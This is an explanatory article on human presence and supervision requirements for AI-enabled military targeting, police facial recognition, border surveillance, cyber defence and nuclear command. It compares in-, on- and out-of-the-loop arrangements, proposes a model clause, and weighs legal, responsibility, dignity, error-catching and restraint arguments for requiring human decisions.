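# Human presence and supervision requirements for AI-enabled security operations

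## How AI is used in security operations

Armed forces, police, border guards and cyber defence teams use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that has learned to recognise patterns from large amounts of data, to find, rank and sometimes act against people and targets. Many governments and the United Nations hold that a human must stay in charge of these uses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans must "always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", according to the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC, 2025). A human presence requirement makes this principle a rule by specifying what part a person must play in a decision, and with what powers, before an AI-enabled system may act. What the rule must cover depends on what the software does and at which point in an operation.

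A security operation is an action by armed forces, police, border guards, intelligence services, cyber defenders or peacekeepers to detect, stop or use force against a threat. Examples include an air strike and a police stop outside a railway station.

### The steps of an operation

Services use different names for the stages of their work, but most operations go through roughly the same seven steps, and AI is already used in each.

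1. Collect data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 separate data sources into its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank.
2. Detect. Computer-vision models in Maven scan live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
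3. Identify. Police face recognition compares a passer-by's face with photographs of wanted people.
4. Rank. Commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and order them by strategic importance, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes.
5. Approve. Here the software mostly moves the paperwork. Maven helps to pass a proposed strike up the chain of command for approval, according to a US government release that Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites.
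6. Act. Several governments have announced air defences that detect, track and intercept incoming threats by themselves.
7. Assess. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a fresh target list within minutes.

The seventh step feeds the first, so the chain is a cycle. The options also narrow along the way, so an officer at the approval step chooses only among those the first four steps have delivered. An error from an early step, such as an old map that still shows a school as part of a military base, looks like every other entry on the officer's screen.

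### Military targeting: Maven and its relatives

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to sift drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. Press accounts often use the name for both the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the models that recognise targets, and the Maven Smart System, the platform officers use. The platform combines the models' detections with radar, intercepted signals, satellite images and documents on a single map.

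CSIS gives the fullest public account of how users carry out a strike with the platform. The models mark a possible target and analysts check the label. A user selects the target, and the software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Since late 2024, users have also been able to question the data in plain English and ask for possible courses of action through Anthropic's large language model, Claude. That arrangement is ending after a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with other AI companies for its classified networks.

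The Maven platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official whose remarks were reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). During the first 38 days of the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS holds that the software speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but the public figures on strikes and staffing are not enough to test this claim because they don't show whether the targets were the right ones. Klare writes that officers supposedly review every target before a strike order, though critics fear that the review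 may become a formality.

Other armed forces have similar tools. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) examines two systems that Israel's forces have used in Gaza. Gospel fuses data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender looks for patterns of behaviour that suggest a person is a combatant. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews all these cases but cautions that, without privileged access, it is hard to establish which techniques a military system contains or what part it played in a particular strike, so these descriptions are tentative.

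### Police, borders and networks

London's Metropolitan Police runs one of Europe's busiest live facial recognition programmes. Officers draw up a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts want to find, which held about 17,000 names in May 2026, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A camera on a van or lamppost then films the crowd. The software converts each face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates on the list, and raises an alert if the similarity meets a threshold set by the police. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, as the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains. An officer who receives an alert compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The system deletes the biometric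 data of everyone who does not match.

Reuters' reporters watched police respond to live facial recognition alerts in Victoria, in central London. After the first alert, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. After the second, half an hour later, they handcuffed someone. Over the year to September 2025, the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces and the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force counted ten false alerts. In a newer arrangement, tested for six months in Croydon, in south London, staff monitored fixed cameras remotely while other officers waited on the ground. More than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).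 The force plans to bring the fixed cameras to the West End by the end of 2026.

Border forces, like the analysts for whom the Pentagon started Project Maven, want AI to watch more ground than people can. They have also used Maven itself, which has detected migrants crossing the southern border of the United States and drug boats in the Caribbean, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a recent book on the project. There is also purpose-built equipment, such as surveillance towers, which the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, counts among the autonomous systems that the defence company Anduril makes. A typical tower pairs radar and cameras with software that sorts whatever moves into people, vehicles and animals, then alerts an agent, who decides whether to drive out and look.

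Cyber defence usually involves stopping a program, an account or a machine. Defensive software learns the normal pattern of logins and traffic on a network, flags departures from it and scores them by urgency. Depending on its settings, the software then either cuts off the affected machine automatically or alerts an analyst, who can do so. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) lists cyber operations, a term that covers both attack and defence, among the defence applications of Anthropic's models, along with intelligence analysis and operational planning. The pressure to skip human approval is probably stronger in cyber defence than in the other three settings because there is less time to act. Guterres has warned that AI-enabled attacks can disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure within minutes, and an analyst may need longer than that to read the alert.

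### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven and the London cameras are decision-support systems, which is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets or suspects, and leaves the act to a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, is an example when it flies in its fully autonomous mode. Trabucco and Larsen cite press reports that Ukrainian forces have used this mode in operations. The drone recognises objects by machine learning and navigates by camera if jamming blocks satellite navigation.

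Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this attention has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence on how wars are fought. A rule that defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without a person does not cover Maven, because an officer clicks to order the strike. This would be true even if the software had found the target, put it at the top of the list, picked the aircraft and drafted the plan of attack.

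A single human approval can be all that separates an AI-enabled targeting system from an autonomous weapon system. Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the process can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier gave the approval by tapping a phone or tablet. That tap is enough to place the system outside a rule about autonomous weapons, however little the soldier knew about the target.

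The law on new weapons has a similar weakness. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. It is unsettled whether this duty covers software that only advises, and Trabucco and Larsen list the question among the pressing legal concerns about decision support. Rules on new weapons do not cover police cameras, because they are not weapons.

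Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because it is the common term, but they point out that it implies the software strengthens a person's judgement, when in many cases the software appears to weaken that judgement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an AI system's actions. When a person is "in the loop", the system cannot act until that person approves. When a person is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

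The British Transport Police (2026) adopted the first arrangement in the policy for their face recognition trial, under which a human always decides whether to engage with someone the system has flagged. An air defence battery that fires automatically while an officer at the console can halt it belongs to the second. The Saker Scout belongs to the third if its operator can no longer call it back. Hardware alone does not determine which arrangement applies. The same battery moves from the second to the third when the officer leaves the console, or when missiles come too fast for anyone to intervene.

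The phrases also describe single steps better than whole operations. A London officer is in the loop for the decision to stop someone, but no officer looks at the millions of faces that the software does not flag, so nobody finds out if it misses a wanted man.

Supervision means that people inside the organisation running a system watch and direct it during use, as the officer in the police van does. Independent oversight means that a body that does not answer to the organisation checks it and its supervisors. For police face recognition in England and Wales, the government's guide lists two regulators, three public bodies that inspect, investigate and check compliance, and the courts. Campaigners challenged the Metropolitan Police in court and lost in April 2026, when a High Court judge ruled the force's use of the technology lawful. Both supervision and independent oversight are needed,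 because a judge who hears a case long after the event cannot call off a mistaken stop, and the officer in the van cannot rule on whether the van should be there.

### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers in war to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and their property, to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. Human rights law governs policing, border control and most other state action outside armed conflict. It protects life, liberty, privacy and equal treatment, and a state needs a legal basis and a good reason to interfere with a person's privacy or liberty. A commander may order a strike on an enemy soldier simply because he is an enemy soldier under humanitarian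 law, whereas human rights law requires a police officer to have grounds that concern the particular person and permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. According to a UK Parliament document, for instance, British police may use live facial recognition only where it is necessary, proportionate and fair, under data protection, equality and human rights law.

The law that applies to an AI system depends on how the system is used. An officer who approves a strike on a missile battery that Maven has marked in Iran works under humanitarian law. Maven also marks groups of people on foot near the Mexican border, but they are civilians, and the agents who respond cannot treat them as enemy targets. International talks have not kept up with the use of the same software in both war and border security. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and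 international peace and security*, the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons deal mainly with humanitarian law, so many states welcomed separate consultations in New York in May 2025 as a chance to discuss such weapons in law enforcement.

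## What counts as human presence

Whether a system has "a human in the loop" often depends on where one draws the loop, though officials, companies and legislators use the phrase as if a system either met it or did not. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car by itself when something is in the way. If the loop is driving as a whole, the driver is "in the loop" because they steer and choose when to switch the system on. If the loop is only speed control, the driver merely watches and is "on the loop". The American jurist James Baker goes further and holds that a human is always in the loop, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, but under that reading every system would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop.

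DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Defense Department should stop using the phrase. A less drastic remedy is to keep it and require whoever writes a rule that uses it to answer four questions in the rule.

1. Place: is the person on site or remote?
2. Timing: do they decide before the system acts, while it acts or afterwards?
3. Scope: does one approval cover a strike, a batch of targets or a whole mission?
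4. Power: may the person approve, veto or abort?

The supervisor's location matters because a person on site may notice what the sensors miss, while a remote supervisor depends on a link that an enemy can jam. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, lists four reasons why live supervision may be impossible: the system has to respond too fast, there are too many systems to watch, there is too much information to take in, or communications are lost. A rule that accepts remote supervision therefore has to specify what the system does when the link drops.

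Boardman and McNeish argue that when nobody can supervise a system live, control in advance may be the only kind available. A commander can restrict where the system operates, for how long and how it may behave, and can set conditions under which it must abort. But the commander then has to foresee the legal and moral problems. A person who decides only after the system has acted can sometimes undo the harm, as when police release someone they stopped by mistake, but cannot undo a strike.

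Apparent disagreements about whether a human is present are often about scope. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft to fly with crewed fighters, and Frank Kendall, then its secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in American football. One call may set off a long series of actions. DiNapoli is tempted to place such a pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

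If nobody responds, a system that needs a person's approval does nothing, while a system that a person can only veto goes ahead. An abort comes after the action has begun, so its value depends on how much time is left to stop it. For example, an operator can call off a drone that is still circling but cannot recall a shell that has been fired.

### Presence, control, responsibility and accountability

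Presence means that a person has an assigned role in the decision. Control means that they can change the outcome, knowingly and in time. Responsibility is the duty, held before anything happens, to see that the decision is right. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome afterwards to someone who can impose consequences.

Presence, control, responsibility and accountability can each exist without the other three. A trainee at an air defence console that does not respond to their commands is only present. An engineer who sets the confidence score required for software to label someone a fighter has some control over who appears on a target list, but may have no part in the decision to strike, no responsibility for any particular strike and no obligation to answer for it later. A commander who is responsible for a battery's fire is still responsible when jamming cuts her off from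 the battery, but if nobody investigates, she never has to answer for what it does. A minister who takes office a week after a mistaken strike may have to answer to parliament for it, although he was not there, could not have stopped it and had no responsibility at the time.

In real accidents these four things are often split between people. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The crew was on the bridge, but the ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally. Control shifted to another station by mistake, and the confused crew was still trying to get it back when the ship turned into the tanker's path. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew, and it later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety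 Board found that the system's design had made the operators' errors more likely. According to a press investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system has faced any known consequences.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A rule that requires only presence can put someone in that position without making the harm less likely.

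### Six hard cases

The table gives a typical answer to each question for six kinds of operation, though the details vary between systems.

| Case | Place | Timing | Scope | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence with a short veto window | On site | Before, by switching it on; during, for a few seconds | Every incoming threat while it is on | Veto |
| Loitering munition that searches an area | Remote | Before launch | Whatever it finds that fits a description | Abort, while the link holds |
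| Target list approved in bulk | Remote | Before the strikes | The whole list | Approve or refuse |
| Face match that leads to a police stop | On site | After the alert, before the stop | One person | Approve or refuse |
| Cyber tool that isolates a hospital's network | Remote | Before, through the settings; afterwards, by reconnecting | Every incident that fits the settings | Reverse |
| Nuclear launch | Remote | Before launch | An attack plan, possibly with many weapons | Approve or refuse |

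The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, shows how little a veto or an approval can mean. A human operator certifies the target, but usually has very little time before the gun automatically fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator said that this involvement approaches "the limits of what humans can react to". Human Rights Watch has argued that when supervision is so limited, the person is effectively out of the loop. A rule requiring a considered decision about each mortar round would in effect ban the gun and leave the soldiers it protects without its protection. A person does have time to think about whether to switch the gun on, where, and with what limits, so a rule should concentrate on that decision.

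A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The person who launches it may approve only a description of the target, such as any radar truck in a certain valley within the next 40 minutes. If an ambulance then parks beside the truck, the approval still stands. If the munition had to send back a picture and wait for an answer, a person could see the ambulance and refuse the attack. The same model of drone can therefore meet or fail a requirement for human presence, depending on its settings.

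An officer who signs once for a list of 80 targets has approved all of them, but the signature does not show that the officer looked at each one. Approving each target separately would fix this, but at the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a five-minute review of each would take 28 hours of work a day. The armed forces would need four officers working eight-hour shifts on nothing else, or they would have to strike fewer targets.

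The face match is the easiest of the six cases. The decision concerns one person, and an officer is there to compare the face, ask a question and let the person go. This case becomes harder if remote staff and officers on the ground divide the work, as in the Croydon trial, because each may rely on the other to check the match. A rule has to specify which of them decides or, as EU law does for some matches, require two people to confirm.

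For weapons and police stops, the safer default is usually to do nothing until a person answers, but a hospital under cyberattack has no such default. The attack may spread to more machines while the defensive tool waits for an analyst, but cutting off the network at once may take away records and equipment that doctors are using to treat patients. The hospital can make many of these decisions in advance by listing what the tool may isolate by itself, such as an office laptop, and what it may isolate only with a person's approval, such as the monitors in intensive care.

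A single approval may launch many nuclear weapons, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The only safeguard is therefore what happens before the order, including how the leader comes to believe that an attack is under way.

### The two-second clerk

Suppose that targeting software sends one proposed strike after another to a clerk at a headquarters. The system cannot strike until the clerk presses "approve", which the clerk always does within two seconds. At the pace of the Iran campaign, the clerk would approve a day's targets in under 12 minutes.

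The four questions all have clear answers here. The clerk is remote, decides before each strike, approves one target at a time and may refuse. Formally, this is stricter than the single signature for 80 targets. But the clerk never refuses, so the same strikes would happen if a machine pressed the button.

The clerk meets the usual definitions of a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch applied the term in 2012 to robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, and the clerk gives that command. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. The clerk fits this definition too, though the scholars call it narrow and misleading. They list nine roles that such a person can play, and the clerk fills several by giving the authorities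 someone to blame, slowing the process by two seconds, proving that a human took part and holding a job that a machine might otherwise have taken. The clerk does not correct errors, which is probably the role most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

Stricter definitions exclude the clerk. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, requires a trained and well-informed person who is accountable for the decision and has enough time to deliberate. The clerk may be well trained and legally accountable but does not deliberate. The British campaign group Article 36 says that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. The clerk's case differs slightly because the screen shows other information, but the clerk can hardly use it in two seconds.

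Under some definitions, whether a clerk who approves targets very quickly has control depends on the reason for the speed. A NATO research group that Boardman and McNeish draw on describes human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system. If a superior demands 1,800 approvals an hour, the clerk lacks that ability. If the clerk could take ten minutes over each target but rushes to go home early, the clerk has the ability but does not use it. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases where people are there mainly to satisfy a policy and lack the time, understanding or power to affect the result. That describes the clerk with the quota better than the one who rushes by choice, although both may give the targets equally little thought.

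A two-second approval may be reasonable when a supervisor is adding a second signature to a colleague's careful review, or when an analyst is blocking an obviously false login. But when the clerk's approval is the only check on a strike, a rule needs a condition about time as well as answers to the four questions.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

States come closest to agreement on human presence in the case of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have made a similar commitment. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) takes note of both statements and calls for more like them. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear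 weapons until states eliminate those weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, including the four whose promises it cites.

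The states' explanations suggest that they disagreed mostly about the resolution's text and the forum for discussing it. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia objected that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover a wider range of risks. RSIS adds that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, which the nuclear powers wanted to avoid.

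The principle still has wide support. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, though all nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons had ended two weeks earlier with no firm commitment to restrict them. Agreement is probably easier on nuclear weapons because launches are rare, a mistake could kill millions, and few leaders would want to give up the decision to launch.

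The statements differ in scope, so they agree less than they appear to. China and the United States promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which includes the warning that reaches the leader and the steps that carry out the order. The Assembly's demand covers the whole command, control and communications system. None of the statements specifies what a person must be able to do at each point, and RSIS notes that "human control" and "oversight" still need definitions.

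This matters most for early warning. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could change how the information is processed, verified and presented. A president who alone can order a launch has kept the promise that China and the United States made, even if software produced the warning, judged it reliable and left less time to question it. RSIS points out that there is little data for training or testing AI on this task, and that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a recommendation because it looks more objective than a human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

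### A model clause

The following clause answers the four questions and adds a condition about time. Italics mark the terms that it leaves open.

No AI-enabled system may carry out a serious action, such as an attack, a police stop or the isolation of an essential service, and nobody may carry one out on its recommendation, until an authorised person has approved it. That person may be on site or remote, but a remote person must keep a working link to the system, or to the people carrying out the action, until it ends. If the link fails, the action must stop if it still can. Before deciding, the person must see the particular target and the evidence for it, and must take at least the minimum review time for that kind of action. Each approval covers one target on one occasion or, for nuclear weapons, one launch order, so nobody may approve a list or an area as a whole. The person may approve,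 refuse or ask for more information, and may abort the action for as long as anyone can stop it. Silence counts as refusal. If an attack leaves no time for approval, a system may act without it, but only to stop incoming munitions or malicious software. A commander or, in cyber defence, the head of the organisation under attack must have set limits on place, duration and response in advance, and a person must watch the system and be able to stop it. This exception never applies to nuclear weapons.

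Under this clause, the police officer could go on working as before. The air defence gun could operate under the exception, and so could the hospital's cyber tool if the hospital had decided beforehand what the tool may cut off. The single signature for 80 targets would be unlawful, as would a loitering munition that attacks without showing its operator the target. Armed forces whose enemies jam their links would object strongly to the ban on such munitions. They could argue that the clause gives enemies a reason to jam, because cutting the link also stops the attack. The reply is that a person who cannot see the target or call off the attack is present only at the launch.

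The terms left open would be hard to negotiate. "A serious action" might or might not include sending a border agent to look at a group of people whom a surveillance tower has flagged. The minimum review time should probably be shorter for a missile battery in the desert than for a man on foot in a town, but if it is too short, a clerk who spends two seconds on each approval will meet the requirement. A house with twelve people in it could count as one target or as twelve. Malicious software is easy to identify as a target, but it may be running on a machine that keeps a patient alive.

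The clause also does not specify what the person must know, who they should be or who checks on them. It does not cover the engineers whose settings determine which targets reach the screen. A clerk could comply with the whole clause by waiting until the minimum time had passed and then pressing "approve" without reviewing the target.

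## Why require a human decision at all

A clerk can comply with the model clause without reviewing the target, and whether that matters depends on why a person is required. Writers on autonomous weapons give five main reasons: the law calls for human judgement, someone must answer for a wrongful killing or arrest, a sorting process should not decide whom to kill or detain, people notice mistakes that machines miss, and the delay a person adds can stop a fight from spreading. Most of the literature is about war, but several of the arguments also apply to policing.

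### Legal judgement

Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that the law already implicitly requires human judgement.

1. The law on the use of force places duties on people, including a duty to judge whether force is justified in the circumstances.
2. This judgement takes interpretation, which a machine that follows rules cannot do.
3. A person may pass the duty on only to another person who can answer for it.
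4. Therefore a person must make the judgement before each use of force.

Asaro's example is the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. A man shooting at looters and a man shooting at a patrol may look the same on camera, but only the second is a lawful target.

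In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin disputes premise 2. He wants to turn the laws of war into limits that a robot's software checks before the robot fires, though he lists this as an unsolved problem. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, doubts that it will work. He argues that the number of civilian deaths an attack may permissibly cause depends on the military advantage, the alternatives and the consequences of waiting, and that weighing these takes a broad understanding of the world. But he concedes that machines can already tell military from civilian objects in some settings, such as air combat. Premise 2 is therefore true of only some operations, and the set of such operations changes as machines improve.

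The philosopher Nathan Wood accepts that people must exercise judgement, but denies that they must do so before each strike. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters applies to attacks rather than weapons, so a commander can meet it by choosing where, when and against what to send a machine. Wood adds that nobody has to infer whether an enemy wants to surrender, because the law requires enemies to show it clearly, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. Machines can recognise such gestures, he argues.

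Wood's reply is less convincing for policing. Asaro extends his argument to arrest, detention and deportation, where due process gives people a right to question both a rule and how officials apply it to them. An officer who chooses where and when to use a camera has not yet judged whether there are grounds to stop any particular passer-by.

### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

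1. Armed forces fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death they cause.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and the more autonomous a weapon is, the less its designers and commander control it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore armed forces should not let highly autonomous weapons choose whom to kill.

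Philosophers call the problem the "responsibility gap". Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's full control but too young to be blamed. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is for someone to answer for killing them. Otherwise, he thinks, we treat them like vermin. He also thinks their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

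Most critics attack premise 2. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility through the chain of command. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the technology ethics institute IEET, points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost every case somebody is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon.

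These replies show that someone can nearly always be held legally responsible. It is less clear that the person deserves it, although it is less unfair to hold a general responsible who volunteered for it than a lieutenant who had no choice. Sparrow himself accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot takes the risk that a shell goes astray. The full responsibility gap would arise only with machines that act on their own reasons.

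A smaller gap in responsibility already exists, and human approval does not close it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. An officer who approves a target that Maven has marked is in much the same position.

### Dignity

Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Sparrow develops the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person.

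1. Anyone who intentionally kills or detains people owes them recognition as persons, which includes considering whether they have a right to be left alone.
2. A machine that sorts people by their data cannot give this recognition.
3. When a machine picks out an individual, nobody else gives it either.
4. Therefore killing or detaining people in this way wrongs them, even if they were lawful targets.

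The usual objection is that accepted weapons do the same. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same title, calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) also notes that other weapons compromise dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons to use several arguments. Wood would reject premise 3 because he thinks the machine only carries out a process and the killing remains the commander's act.

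Sparrow concedes that if the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He thinks even conventional disrespect is enough to justify a ban. Convention also determines what counts as an insult to a corpse, and few people conclude from this that such insults don't matter.

The dignity argument is probably stronger in policing than in war, because police have no equivalent of an artillery barrage and are supposed to know whom they are using force against, and why. If the argument is sound, it is also wrong for a clerk to approve the use of force after a two-second glance, which gives the target hardly more recognition than the software did.

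### Error-catching

Another reason to require a human decision is that people and machines make different mistakes. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) treats the person as a fail-safe, citing experiments in which researchers found inputs that fool image-recognition software but would not fool a human.

1. Machines make some mistakes that a person would notice.
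2. A reviewer will have the time, information and independence to notice these mistakes and stop them.
3. The reviewer will prevent more harm than they cause.
4. Therefore a person should review what the machine proposes.

Measurement can settle this argument, but not the arguments from responsibility and dignity. Amoroso and colleagues defend premise 1 but give a troubling example of how premise 2 can fail. According to press investigations they cite, an Israeli source spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male, although the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

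Arkin's doubts about human conduct in battle count against premise 3, but how much harm a reviewer can do depends on the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who may only reject targets cannot add an unlawful one, though rejecting a lawful one may leave people undefended. A reviewer who may also choose other targets can wrongly reject a lawful target or add an unlawful one.

### Restraint

The last argument is about how wars start and spread.

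1. Automated systems on opposing sides can react to each other faster than leaders can follow.
2. They can therefore start or widen a conflict that no leader chose.
3. A required human decision slows events enough for leaders to stop them.
4. Therefore a person should decide before a system uses force.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, which argues for a ban, lists escalation and failures that cascade at machine speed among its concerns. Asaro also raises this danger, comparing it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. The crash shows how automated systems can accelerate a failure, but it is little evidence of how likely this is between armies.

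Premise 3 holds only if leaders can use the time. A nuclear missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection would leave leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that a false alarm would be so dangerous that people would have to check the machine's warning, which could use up all the minutes saved.

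Delay is also a military disadvantage. Sparrow expects weapons that need human approval to lose to those that do not, so once one state drops the requirement, others will have a strong incentive to follow. He therefore thinks human approval solves the problem only in the short to medium term. This suggests that a rule based on restraint has to bind both sides. A programmed pause would delay action just as well as a person, but someone would still have to use the pause to decide what to do.

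### The case against requiring a person

Opponents of requiring a human decision say that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, that a faster response may save the people under attack, and that requiring a human may make the outcome worse.

Arkin made an earlier version of this case in 2010, giving six reasons to expect that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

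1. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
2. It will have better sensors than a person.
3. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
4. It need not force new information to fit what it already expects, a human habit that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
5. It can combine more information, faster.
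6. It could watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes.

Arkin contrasts this with a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

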